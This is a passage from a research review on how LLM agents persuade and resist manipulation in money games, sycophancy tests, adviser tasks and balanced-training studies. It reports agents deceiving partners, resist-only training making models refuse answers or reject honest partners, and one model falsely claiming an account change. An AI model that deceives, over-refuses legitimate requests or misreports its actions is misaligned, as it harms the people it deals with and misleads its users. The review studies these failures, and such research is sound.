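A model that persuades well may not resist persuasion well, so one test may not cover both. In *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026), eight ordinary assistant models played 280 games of an earlier version of the same money game, and each model received one rating for persuading and another for resisting. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked first at persuading and fifth at resisting, while GPT-5.2 ranked first at resisting and fifth at persuading.

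The rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.33, but eight models are too few to establish that the link is weak. The ordinary correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of their order, was 0.63. The later tournament is better evidence. Among its fifteen agents, the correlation between winning as a requester and winning as a holder was only 0.14, though Sadab and colleagues note that even this sample is too small to rule out a moderate link.

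Studies of changes in opinion also disagree about whether persuasive models are harder to persuade. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation. In the same study, o4-mini was good at both persuading and resisting. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), the most effective persuaders were also the most easily persuaded. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models differed far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others, which fits the holder's larger role in the money games. Because these results are mixed, it is safest to test an agent in the role it will have.

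Every model in AREG had a higher rating for resisting than for persuading, which Sakhawat and Sadab interpret as a general advantage for the defender. Much of this gap comes from the scoring. All ratings started at 1,500, and the formula set the expected result at half the money when the requester and holder had equal ratings. Requesters took only about 20% on average, so persuasion ratings fell and resistance ratings rose. A low average was to be expected, because the instructions told holders to minimise their losses.

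AREG suggests that asking for proof may help an agent resist persuasion. Holders that asked for proof or credentials tended to keep more of their money (a correlation of 0.38), while those that explicitly refused tended to keep slightly less (−0.14). This is consistent with the finding about first replies, because a holder that asks for proof has conceded nothing yet. The negative correlation doesn't show that refusing is harmful, since holders under heavier pressure may refuse more often. An agent that asks for proof can still help an honest partner who supplies it, but neither game gave requesters a way to prove anything.

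### When the persuader matters more

Four models were holders in both money games, and all four lost more in AREG.

| Holder | Average loss in AREG | Average loss in the later tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.2% | 1.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.5% | 10.8% |

One possible reason is deception. AREG's requesters played a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, and Sakhawat and Sadab saw them invent people, organisations and hardships. The later tournament's rules forbade deception, although they also allowed requesters to make up a story about the person in need. Reasoning may be another cause, because both agents in the later tournament had to reason in writing before each message. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that models with a switchable thinking mode resisted persuasion markedly better with it on. The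 opponents and the holder's instructions also differed, so the comparison can't separate these causes. It does show that a model's losses in one version of the game are a poor predictor of its losses in another.

How much each side matters also depends on the set-up. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested four persuaders against three listener models on 60 scenarios from areas such as healthcare and personal finance. One persuader, a four-billion-parameter model that they had trained with reinforcement learning, won full agreement in 45% to 75% of conversations, depending on the listener. The untrained persuaders won it in 10% to 38%. The persuader accounts for 83% of the variance among the twelve agreement rates, and the listener for 7%. Even without the trained persuader, the shares are 67% and 8%.

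The listeners had much less freedom than the holders in the money games, because each followed a detailed personality profile and a checklist of when to accept, reject or end the conversation. Different models tend to behave alike when they follow the same checklist, so the choice of listener model explains less of the variation in outcomes. The holders had to decide for themselves what counted as a reasonable donation. Some of the differences between them may reflect how strictly each model followed the instruction to keep the money. Sadab and colleagues didn't test holders without that instruction, and an agent trained on joint welfare might have no comparable reason to refuse.

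Optimising the attacker changes how much the outcome depends on each side, even without such a checklist. Wang and colleagues published twelve average surpluses for ultimatum bargaining, one for each of six targets before a search optimised the attacker's instructions and one for each after. The attacker's instructions account for more than four-fifths of the variance among these averages, and the rest divides about equally between the target's identity and the interaction between the two. These shares aren't directly comparable with the tournament's, because averaging over 20 games removes most of the chance variation and each target faced an attacker tuned to it.

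Both versions of the attacker ran on GPT-5.2, so identifying attackers only by model would have hidden the whole effect. The tournament's 2% figure comes from models that wrote their appeals without searching for profitable ones, but an opponent with money at stake has good reason to search. All six targets lost money to such attackers, though choosing a resistant model still helped, since average losses ranged from 2.4 for Kimi-K2 to 25 for GPT-OSS-120B.

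## How can good judgment be told apart from stubbornness?

An agent that ignored every message would have done well in most of the experiments described so far, but it would do badly in a Stag Hunt, where hunters catch a stag only if all of them go after it. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four different ordinary models play this game. Each got 10 points if all four hunted the stag. If anyone hunted a hare instead, the hare hunters got 3 points each and the stag hunters got nothing. The cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each player could broadcast one word, usually "stag", before choosing.

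A player's promise to hunt the stag is "cheap talk", meaning that nothing binds the player to keep it. But a player who plans to hunt a hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it has no reason to make that promise falsely.

Talking helped less when the models played a public goods game in which they could also pay to punish one another. Messages raised contributions to the shared pool from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Contributions always increase the group's total in this game, so the punishments must account for the fall. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that signalled cooperation became targets.

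Persuasion can also spread cooperation. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on another model's arguments for cooperating and placed it in a team with four unmodified copies. The team debated and voted on each move in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against another team. The fine-tuned member raised the team's cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%. The rate was 38% when that member could announce its vote but not argue for it.

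One agent fine-tuned to argue for defection cut cooperation in a group of Llama models from 62% to 13%. Teammates that ignored arguments would have been safe from this agent, but they also couldn't have benefited from one that argued for cooperation.

### Hits and false alarms

A low concession rate therefore doesn't show that an agent has good judgment. To find out, an experimenter has to measure how often the agent yields when the other side is right (the hit rate, H) and how often it yields when the other side is wrong (the false-alarm rate, F). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, combines these rates into two numbers:

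d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. The theory assumes that each request leaves the agent with some conviction that the other side is right, and that the agent yields when this conviction passes a threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average conviction for justified requests and the average for unjustified ones. Readiness to concede is measured by c, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the agent yields easily.

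Suppose the lathe seller's agent grants 80% of justified discount requests and 60% of unjustified ones. Its developer then trains it to resist manipulation, and the rates fall to 30% and 13%.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| After | 0.30 | 0.13 | −0.52 | −1.13 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The agent now yields far less often, but it is no better at telling justified requests from unjustified ones. Out of 100 of each, it refuses 47 more of the unjustified requests and 50 more of the justified ones.

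The change can still benefit the owner if more than about 52% of requests are unjustified, assuming both mistakes cost the same amount. A stubborn agent may therefore suit a marketplace where swindlers are common. But the owner has to know how common they are, whereas a higher d′ would help in any marketplace.

A single accuracy score doesn't separate a model's discrimination (how well it can tell when to act) from its threshold for acting. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test of when a model should call a software tool. Two small models, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Dong and colleagues also lowered a model's threshold without significantly changing its discrimination, by adding a fixed pattern to its internal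 activity. Training on correct answers improved discrimination but also moved the threshold.

### Users who are right and users who are wrong

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured how often seven ordinary assistant models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones. They asked each model questions in law, health, science, mathematics and other subjects, and kept the questions it answered the same way all four times. A simulated user then pushed a wrong answer if the model had been right, or the right answer if it had been wrong. The wording was the same in both cases, for example "That's not right. I work in this field", followed by a request to change the answer. The user could only send messages, and no money was involved.

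The messages from users who claimed expertise contained no arguments, but they were useful because they named an answer the model could reconsider. GPT-6 Luna corrected 3% of its wrong answers when the user only asked it to double-check, and 61% when a user who claimed expertise proposed the right answer. When such a user pushed a wrong answer, it gave up 7% of its right ones.

GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro were best at telling when to give in, with d′, a measure of this ability, between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9 and yielded easily. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time regardless of who was right, so a test that counted only successful corrections would have ranked it first.

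In some conversations, the user cited a textbook without reporting what it said, and the model couldn't look it up. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong. Compared with plain disagreement, citations made five of the seven models more likely to concede and made four of them worse at telling when the user was right. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave up 97% of its right answers when the user cited an invented book, and corrected 93% of its wrong ones when the user cited a real book. Similarly, an invented marketplace rule sounds like evidence, but the agent often can't check it.

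More forceful wording added little, and the two GPT-6 models yielded less often to stronger statements than to milder ones.

These d′ values partly reflect the questions. The ones a model gets right are probably easier for it, which gives it better reason to keep its answer, so a model can score well without being good at judging users. Difficulty may instead have lowered d′ in a similar experiment with groups. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models from 2024 the answers of six simulated peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected only 51.5% of their wrong ones. The pooled rates give a d′ of about −0.3, and three of the four models yielded more readily to a wrong group than to a right one. Qu and colleagues point out that the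 peers gave only answers, without reasons, which may be enough to make a model doubt itself but not to help it solve a problem it had failed.

### An instruction to demand evidence

Basta and colleagues then gave three of the models a longer instruction to re-check an answer when a user insisted, claimed expertise or appealed to other people's opinions, but to change it only for an argument or fact that held up. If the user gave no reasons, the models were to ask for them. The table shows the results when users claimed authority.

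| Model | Instruction | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.07 | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Demand evidence | 0.32 | 0.01 | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Demand evidence | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Demand evidence | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.33 | −0.93 |

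With the instruction, GPT-6 Luna became much less likely to change its answers, and the small rise in its d′ could easily be due to chance. Users were able to correct half as many errors as before. The smallest model, Ministral 3 3B, gave in more often to users who were wrong.

Llama's starting d′ means little because its original rates were so close to 100%, so its apparently large improvement is hard to interpret. A much shorter warning against simply agreeing with the user also raised its d′ just as far. The instruction did better than that warning only when users cited textbooks. Those textbooks were real only when the user was right, so Llama may have just recognised the real ones.

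The instruction mostly shifted c because users who were right had no more evidence to offer than users who were wrong, so a model that required evidence rejected both. The models asked clarifying questions in about 17% of conversations, but the scripted user never answered. A real expert could have explained the correction, so the instruction might work better outside this test.

### When the agent can check

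The second experiment by Basta and colleagues supports that explanation. The same seven models worked as customer-support agents for an invented company. A user asked to change the email address on an account, and the agent could do this only if a system note showed that the user had passed verification. The user then applied pressure much as before, by citing authority, other people's opinions or a source, or by repeating the demand.

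Five of the models never made the change without valid verification, in 960 conversations each, and they made it for at least 98% of verified users. Llama was one of them, although it had abandoned nearly all its correct answers in the first experiment. This time it had a trustworthy note, so it did not need to judge the user's claims.

In the conversations that Basta and colleagues analysed, the two smallest models failed in different ways. Ministral 3B changed the address without verification in 36% of conversations where the user claimed authority, but in at most 5% of those with any other kind of pressure. Ministral 8B rarely made that mistake, but of the verified users, it refused half and falsely told 20% that it had made a change. Ministral 8B would have scored well on a security test that included only impostors.

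All the scenarios were versions of a single request under an explicit rule, and a bargaining agent seldom gets such a clear signal. But the contrast with the first experiment suggests that giving an agent something to check may help more than telling it to be careful.

### Good and bad advisers

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six ordinary models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks where a wrong choice would do damage in real life. In four tasks, the agent had to follow links between websites to find a safe download among pages with viruses and scams. In ten, it had to pick the best of four online listings for an item while avoiding a scam. In the other ten, it had to choose which of four code changes to merge, only one of which fixed a security flaw safely. An adviser running on GPT-5 had the right answer and sent written suggestions,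 either to help the agent or to mislead it.

The agents succeeded in 71.2% of tasks without an adviser, 91.1% with a helpful one and 30.6% with a harmful one. Ignoring the adviser would therefore have lowered their success rate by about 20 percentage points when it was helpful and raised it by about 41 when it was harmful.

To find out why the agents followed bad advice, Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate each suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best move). Harmful suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The researchers conclude that the models recognized the adviser's intentions but trusted it anyway. That is plausible, but the agents rated the actions, not the adviser's intentions, and the averages don't show whether an agent followed the same suggestions it rated badly. Claude Opus 4.8 rated harmful suggestions at only −0.17 on average, so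 poor judgment may explain some of its failures.

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they warned the agent in its instructions that the advice might be manipulative and told it to follow the advice only if it believed the advice was correct.

The second, called a vigilance harness, splits the decision into three separate queries. In one, the agent reads the advice and extracts the recommended action. In another, it rates that action without seeing the advice. In the last, it chooses an action as if it had no adviser. The software keeps an estimate λ of how useful the adviser is, which starts at 0.5 and changes with the ratings. If the recommended action differs from the agent's own choice, the software follows the advice only when λ is above τ, the agent's usual success rate without help.

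| | Success with harmful adviser | Success with helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness removed most of the harm, but also most of the benefit. With a helpful adviser, agents using it did less than 3 points better than agents with no adviser.

This follows from the formula. In a task with only one decision, a positive rating v raises λ from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.25v², so an agent that usually succeeds 70% of the time follows the advice only if it rates the action above about 0.89. When Robinson and colleagues set τ to 0.5 instead, the agent followed any advice that it rated above zero. This raised average success across the shopping and code tasks from about 78% to 97% with a helpful adviser, and lowered it from 65% to 57% with a harmful one. Changing τ makes the agent more or less ready to concede,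 but its ability to tell good advice from bad comes from the ratings.

The lower threshold failed in the web tasks, where success fell with both kinds of adviser. The models rated even helpful steps there at only 0.05 on average, perhaps because every website looked dangerous to them. Changing τ can't compensate for ratings that don't separate good steps from bad ones.

Rating an action separately from the message would help a bargaining agent resist some lies. If the query leaves out the buyer's message, an invented price rule can't affect the rating, so the agent would still rate selling the lathe for $850 as a loss. But the rating would also leave out true information that only the partner has, such as how much the partner values an item.

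### Matching honest and lying partners

Bargaining experiments rarely include the honest partners needed to measure H. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery trials, for example, the better-informed side usually misled the other, so the credulity scores can't show whether the agents would have believed honest partners more readily.

A better test would pair honest and lying partners who make the same request in the same words. Suppose the lathe's owner asks for $1,100 but tells the agent to give real training schools 15% off, a price of $935. Every buyer claims to be a training school and asks for the discount, but only half are telling the truth. H is the share of real schools that get the discount, and F is the share of impostors that do.

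If a genuine sender and an impostor sent identical messages and the agent had no other information, it couldn't tell them apart, and d′ would be zero for even the best agent. The agent needs some way to check, such as a searchable register of schools or a question an impostor would struggle to answer. The test then measures whether the agent uses that check and believes the result.

An agent might still pass by learning a crude rule, such as that claims to be a school need checking and all other claims are false. Dong and colleagues avoided a similar problem by showing each tool in one situation where it would help and another where it would do harm, and pairing it with a second tool for which the answers were reversed. The lathe test could likewise include buyers who ask for a lower price because of a damaged part, with an inspection report that confirms the damage in half the trials. An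 agent that always accepted one type of claim and rejected the other would then be right only half the time.

Scripted partners keep the messages identical, but they can't adapt to what the agent writes. If partners write their own messages, someone has to label the lies afterwards. The rules in *PieArena* would work for this labeling. They count a statement as a lie only if the speaker presents it as fact and, in making it, invents something that isn't in the instructions or misstates their own limits or a rule.

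The test also needs a third partner who makes the same offers without claiming anything, to separate the effect of the lies from that of greedy offers. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation in which a seller running on Claude Sonnet 5 made a false claim about its costs, and the GPT-5.1 buyer repeated it when explaining its decision. As the paper notes, this doesn't show that the claim persuaded the buyer, which might have accepted the same price anyway.

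An agent can grant part of the discount a buyer asks for, so the experimenter should record prices as well as whether the agent yielded. An agent that sells to real schools for $935 and to impostors for $1,090 has been useful to its owner even if it gave everyone some discount.

Running the test on one model before and after sum-of-rewards training would show whether that training makes it yield more to everyone or makes it worse at telling honest partners from lying ones. The test would need many negotiations, because with 100 honest and 100 lying partners, a d′ of 0.59 has a margin of error of about ±0.37. Halving that margin would take four times as many partners.

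## Does training against manipulation harm dealings with honest partners?

The easiest way to train an agent against manipulation is to show it examples of refusing. Sadab and colleagues trained their distilled money holder this way, and it never faced a request that it should have granted.

A few groups have measured how much training against manipulation harms partners who are right. They compare resist-only training, in which every example rejects bad influence, with balanced training, in which some examples reject bad influence and others accept good influence. Nearly all of these experiments used ordinary models that answered questions. The other side could only send messages, and no money was at stake.

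### Persuasion-Balanced Training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduces Persuasion-Balanced Training. Its training examples come from arguments between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about trivia questions with known answers.

Both models first answer without seeing each other's reply, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. They then alternate for up to four turns. At each turn the software generates several replies, so the conversation branches into a tree. A branch ends when the two models agree. A model playing the persuader argues from logic, emotion or its own credibility, and a model playing the listener has instructions either to be receptive or to resist.

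The software then scores every reply in the tree:

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′)

Here correct(y) is 1 if reply y gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. The sum is over the replies y′ that directly follow y. A reply therefore gets credit for the right answers it leads to as well as for its own.

Suppose a model has correctly said that Rolls-Royce bought Bentley in 1931, and its partner insists on 1998. If the model replies "I disagree", that reply contains no answer and scores 0 by itself, but it scores 2 if two correct replies follow. Accepting 1998 ends the branch with a score of 0. The two replies become a preference pair, with "I disagree" as the better one. If the model had started with 1998 and its partner had argued for 1931, the same scoring would favour accepting the correction.

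Stengel-Eskin and colleagues kept only pairs in which the two replies led to different answers. Most of these pairs rewarded resisting persuasion, so the researchers discarded some of them until pairs that rewarded accepting it were equally common. They first trained each model to imitate the better replies, then trained it on the pairs with preference optimisation. They repeated the training three times for each model with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples.

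The table gives the average results for Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the two that produced the examples. In the misinformation test, an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds. In the challenge test, a user only asked whether the model was sure. The last two columns come from new trivia dialogues, half of which pushed the model away from a right answer and half towards one.

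| Training | Adopted misinformation | Accuracy before challenge | Accuracy after challenge | Right when pushed to a wrong answer | Right when pushed to the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accept-only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resist-only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Balanced | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

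Resist-only training protected best against misinformation, but it cut the model's accuracy on trivia questions, measured before any challenge, from 73.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy varied widely across the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 27.8 points, compared with 2.5 for balanced training. In some runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all. This may partly explain its resistance to misinformation, since a model that gives no answer can't adopt a false one.

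The trade-off is clearer in Mistral-7B. Resist-only training raised the share of right answers the model kept from 25% to 65%, but lowered the share of corrections it accepted from 66% to 22%. Its signal-detection criterion for conceding (c) rose from about −0.5 to 0.6, meaning it conceded less readily, while its ability to tell good corrections from bad ones (d′) stayed slightly below zero. Balanced training raised d′ to about 0.3. The model then kept 53% of its right answers and accepted 59% of corrections, still slightly below the untrained model's 66%.

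A stubborn model can also mislead an honest partner. In one dialogue, the partner correctly said that Martin Peters had scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final. The resist-only model defended its earlier mistake by claiming that a German player had put that ball into his own net.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also paired the 70B model with an untrained 8B model to discuss questions as a team. The smaller model was trying to help but was wrong more often. Without special training, the larger model often gave in to its partner, particularly when the larger model had answered first. Balanced training of the larger model raised average team accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and made it matter much less which model answered first. The resist-only version always disagreed and sometimes wouldn't answer, which made it the weaker member of the team.

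A formula based on several features of the dialogue predicted with 96% accuracy whether a balanced model would give in. The only two features with a significant effect were the probability the model assigned to its own answer and the probability it assigned to its partner's. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. Relying on these probabilities is a sensible way to settle a trivia question, because the more probable answer is usually right. It would help the seller of the lathe much less, since a model has no stored knowledge of whether a particular school exists.

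### Resisting good advice as well as bad

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found a similar trade-off using DuET-PD, a test with 2,246 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 1,300 cover professional knowledge such as law and health, and 946 ask for the safe response to a risky situation. After the model answers, a persuader spends three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. The persuader's seven techniques include logic, expert endorsement, appeals to fear or guilt, and simple repetition.

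Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on half the questions and tested it on the other half. In the resist-only training set, the persuader was always wrong and the preferred response was a rebuttal. The balanced set added examples where the persuader was right and the preferred response was agreement. They also tried instructing the model to weigh the evidence carefully, with no training. The table shows how often the model changed its answer by the third turn.

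| Treatment | Knowledge: accepted the right answer | Knowledge: gave up the right answer | Safety: accepted the right answer | Safety: gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
| Cautious instruction | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Resist-only training | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Balanced training | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

After resist-only training, the model almost never changed its answers about safety. It had become much better at choosing the safe response unaided, so only about 47 mistakes were left to correct in the test. Those were probably the hardest ones, but the persuader still changed the model's answer in only about four of some 330 conversations. More resist-only data made the model harder to mislead and harder to correct.

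Balanced training worked well on safety questions but poorly on knowledge questions. On safety, d′ rose from about −1.0 to 1.6. On knowledge, it rose only from about 0.4 to 0.6, and the model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers. One likely reason is that training raised the model's unaided accuracy from 72% to 89% on safety but left it at about 37% on knowledge. A model that can't tell which answer is right has little basis for deciding which persuader to believe.

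Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, studied persuasion by groups of agents. They named the problem after the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory. In one version of their test, five agents work together to convince another of a false answer. One proposes it, one invents supporting details, one claims that everyone agrees, one poses as an authority, and one expresses doubts before agreeing. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 99.5% of the answers it had got right on its own.

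Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples of successful resistance, on examples of accepting help, or on both. The examples of help included the group correcting a mistake and adding detail to a right answer. The model gave up 18.2% of its right answers to the five deceivers after training on resistance examples alone, and 21.5% after training on both kinds.

In another test, the other agents all supported the right answer. The resist-only model still abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had got right on its own, while the model trained on both kinds of example abandoned 1.1%. The resist-only model had apparently learned to treat whatever a group said as false, which is worse for an honest partner than being ignored. The test covers only questions the model had already answered correctly, so it doesn't show how often either model would have let a group correct a mistake.

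Where balanced training worked well, it reduced protection only slightly in both studies. The Mandela-effect model lost about three points, and the DuET-PD model lost about 13 points on safety but regained nearly all of its willingness to accept corrections.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models with a reward for keeping their opinion when someone tried to change it. The average change in opinion fell by 62% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger. They report that the models' general abilities, such as programming, did not suffer. But this reward is most likely to damage the models' ability to change their opinion when given a good argument, and they report no test of that.

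### Good and bad sources that look alike

Mixing the two kinds of example isn't always enough. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B some evidence for one of two answers, then a message from a source that asserted the other. Some sources only applied pressure, while others stated how often they were right. A source that is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, so the model should ignore it.

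Yang and Yeung trained the model on examples of resisting pressure and examples of accepting a reliable source, and varied the weight given to the second kind. With no weight on the acceptance examples, the model never followed a reliable source and rejected a useless one 85% of the time. With the highest weight, it followed the reliable source 97% of the time and never rejected the useless one. No weight in between handled both sources well. Before training, the model had followed the reliable source 67% of the time and rejected the useless one 52% of the time, so the training removed some of the model's existing ability to tell the two sources apart.

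This happened because none of the examples showed an unreliable source making the same kind of statement as a reliable one, so the model could score well by accepting every statement of that kind. The trivia dialogues avoided this problem because persuaders used the same styles of argument for right and wrong answers. A developer who trains a bargaining agent to resist flattery and accept inspection reports would recreate the problem unless some of the reports were forged.

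Yang and Yeung fixed the problem by adding examples in which the right response depended on the numbers. The model should switch to a source's answer only if the source's reliability is greater than the model's confidence in its own answer. For example, if a source that is right 75% of the time disagrees, the model should switch if it is 70% sure of its answer, but not if it is 80% sure. After preference optimisation on such cases, the model made the right choice 84% of the time, up from 64%. Training it only to imitate the right responses lowered the figure to 50%. But Xu and colleagues got good results from imitation, possibly because their examples included the reasoning that led to each answer.

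The new skill had a serious weakness because the model learned to rely on a source's own claims of reliability. When an independent audit contradicted those claims, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time after training, down from 46% before. The training would still help honest partners, but a dishonest buyer could benefit just as much by claiming to be a verified school with a perfect payment record.

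### Navigators and deceivers in one city

These tests exposed the model to one persuader or one united group at a time. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a marketplace by mixing honest and manipulative agents in one population. Its simulation placed 150 navigators and 100 deceivers on a simplified map of New York. Each navigator tried to reach a destination while avoiding places with billboards. The deceivers earned advertising revenue by talking navigators into visiting those places. Navigators also gave one another advice, and no agent could see which type it was talking to.

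All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model. Over ten rounds, Sinha and colleagues retrained both the navigators and the deceivers on journeys they had labelled desirable or undesirable. The navigators learned to reach their destinations and avoid billboards, and got no reward for helping one another. The deceivers could influence a navigator only through messages.

| Navigators | Reached destination | Visited a billboard | Reached destination without visiting a billboard | Followed honest advice | Followed deceptive advice |
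|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 76.0% | 17.3% | 11.8% | 6.6% |
| Safest version (round 8) | 44.7% | 70.7% | 24.0% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| Most successful version (round 10) | 57.3% | 76.0% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 7.3% |

The safest version came from round 8 and the most successful from round 10. In round 10, 17 more navigators reached their destinations than before training, but a rise in journeys that passed a billboard on the way accounts for 16 of those 17. The round 8 version visited fewer billboards than the untrained one and reached its destination slightly less often.

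Some of these differences could be due to chance. The drop in billboard visits from 76.0% to 70.7% amounts to only eight navigators. The rise in success from 46.0% to 57.3% is larger, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty, and round 10 was the best of nine retrained versions. But the deceivers were also improving, so a navigator that did no better in a later round may still have become harder to fool.

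All nine retrained versions of the navigator followed honest advice more often than the original did. Over-refusal, the share of honest suggestions that navigators didn't follow, fell from 88.2% to 83.1% in round 8 and 83.5% in round 10. These rates are still very high, but they probably overstate the problem, since they include suggestions that a navigator ignored because it knew a better route.

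Of the navigators that initially rejected a deceptive suggestion, 84.6% still ended up at a billboard. The share was 56.6% among those that met one deceiver and 94.8% among those that met several. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to persuasion that builds up over many conversations. That may be right, but a navigator that wanders for longer also meets more deceivers and passes more billboards. A run with no deceivers would show how many navigators visit billboards anyway.

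### What is the right answer in a bargain?

All these experimenters could label their examples because they knew the right answer. A trivia question has a correct answer, and a journey either passes a billboard or doesn't. A bargain may have many acceptable outcomes, and choosing between them requires a standard of fairness.

Splitting the surplus equally would price the lathe at $1,100, and a 15% discount for real schools would lower that to $935. An owner who only wants the best price would hold out for nearly $1,300. A developer could build a tree of bargaining dialogues and score each reply by the deals it leads to, but developers would disagree about which replies are stubborn and which are fair.

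Scoring replies by the total surplus would repeat the flaw of sum-of-rewards training, because selling to the impostor for $850 would count as much as a fair sale. Counting only the owner's surplus would fix that, but it would penalize every concession that still led to a sale, including the discount the owner wanted to give schools.

A true claim may also not justify a concession. A model should change its answer if a partner proves that Rolls-Royce bought Bentley in 1931, but a seller may owe nothing to a buyer who proves that its budget is tight. Balanced training for bargaining would therefore need true claims that justify a lower price and true claims that don't, along with false versions of both. Otherwise the agent could learn to give a discount to anyone who tells the truth.

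Refusing an honest partner also hurts the agent's own side. Suppose a real school can pay at most $1,000, but the owner's agent has learned to reject anything below $1,100. There is no sale, although at $935 the school would have gained $65 and the owner $35. In the trivia tests, by contrast, a model that rejected a good correction lost only a point of accuracy.

### The missing test

No published study seems to have taken a cooperatively trained agent, hardened it against manipulation and then measured its generosity to honest partners. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest work on bargaining. It trained three small ordinary models to protect the interests of the person they act for. The tasks included negotiating a rent and giving financial advice.

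In the bargaining tasks, the reward was U − 0.5L, where U measures progress on the person's task and L is the share of damaging private information, such as a maximum budget, that an opponent could work out from the reply. Training cut leakage from 37% to 6% for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and raised its task score from 58% to 63%. In the advice tasks, the models had to choose the best option when some of the material was manipulative. Another model, Marin-8B, improved from 52% to 80% correct.

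These scores did not measure what an honest counterpart received, so a negotiator would have lost no reward for pressing a fair landlord as hard as a dishonest one. Huang and colleagues also designed the advice tasks so that the manipulative material never contained anything useful. An agent could therefore safely ignore everything outside its approved sources. In a real negotiation, an agent with that habit would also ignore honest partners.

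Huang and colleagues looked for false or misleading statements in 500 replies from each model, before and after training. Such statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, at similar rates before and after, which is reassuring for honest partners. By contrast, the bargaining agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues rewarded for their own profit became less honest. An agent can apparently learn to guard its owner's interests without learning to lie if it is rewarded for guarding information and completing the task.

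Piche and colleagues trained agents to both cooperate and withstand a greedy opponent, but did not then train them to resist manipulative messages.

Training a cooperator against manipulation with refusals alone could teach it never to give up a coin. Under the rules of Trust-and-Split, it would then play like a greedy agent. Its honest partner's average would fall from 50 points to 25, while the agent's own average would rise from 50 to 52.5, so an owner who looked only at the agent's score would think the training had worked.

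## Can reward training produce cooperation that is hard to exploit?

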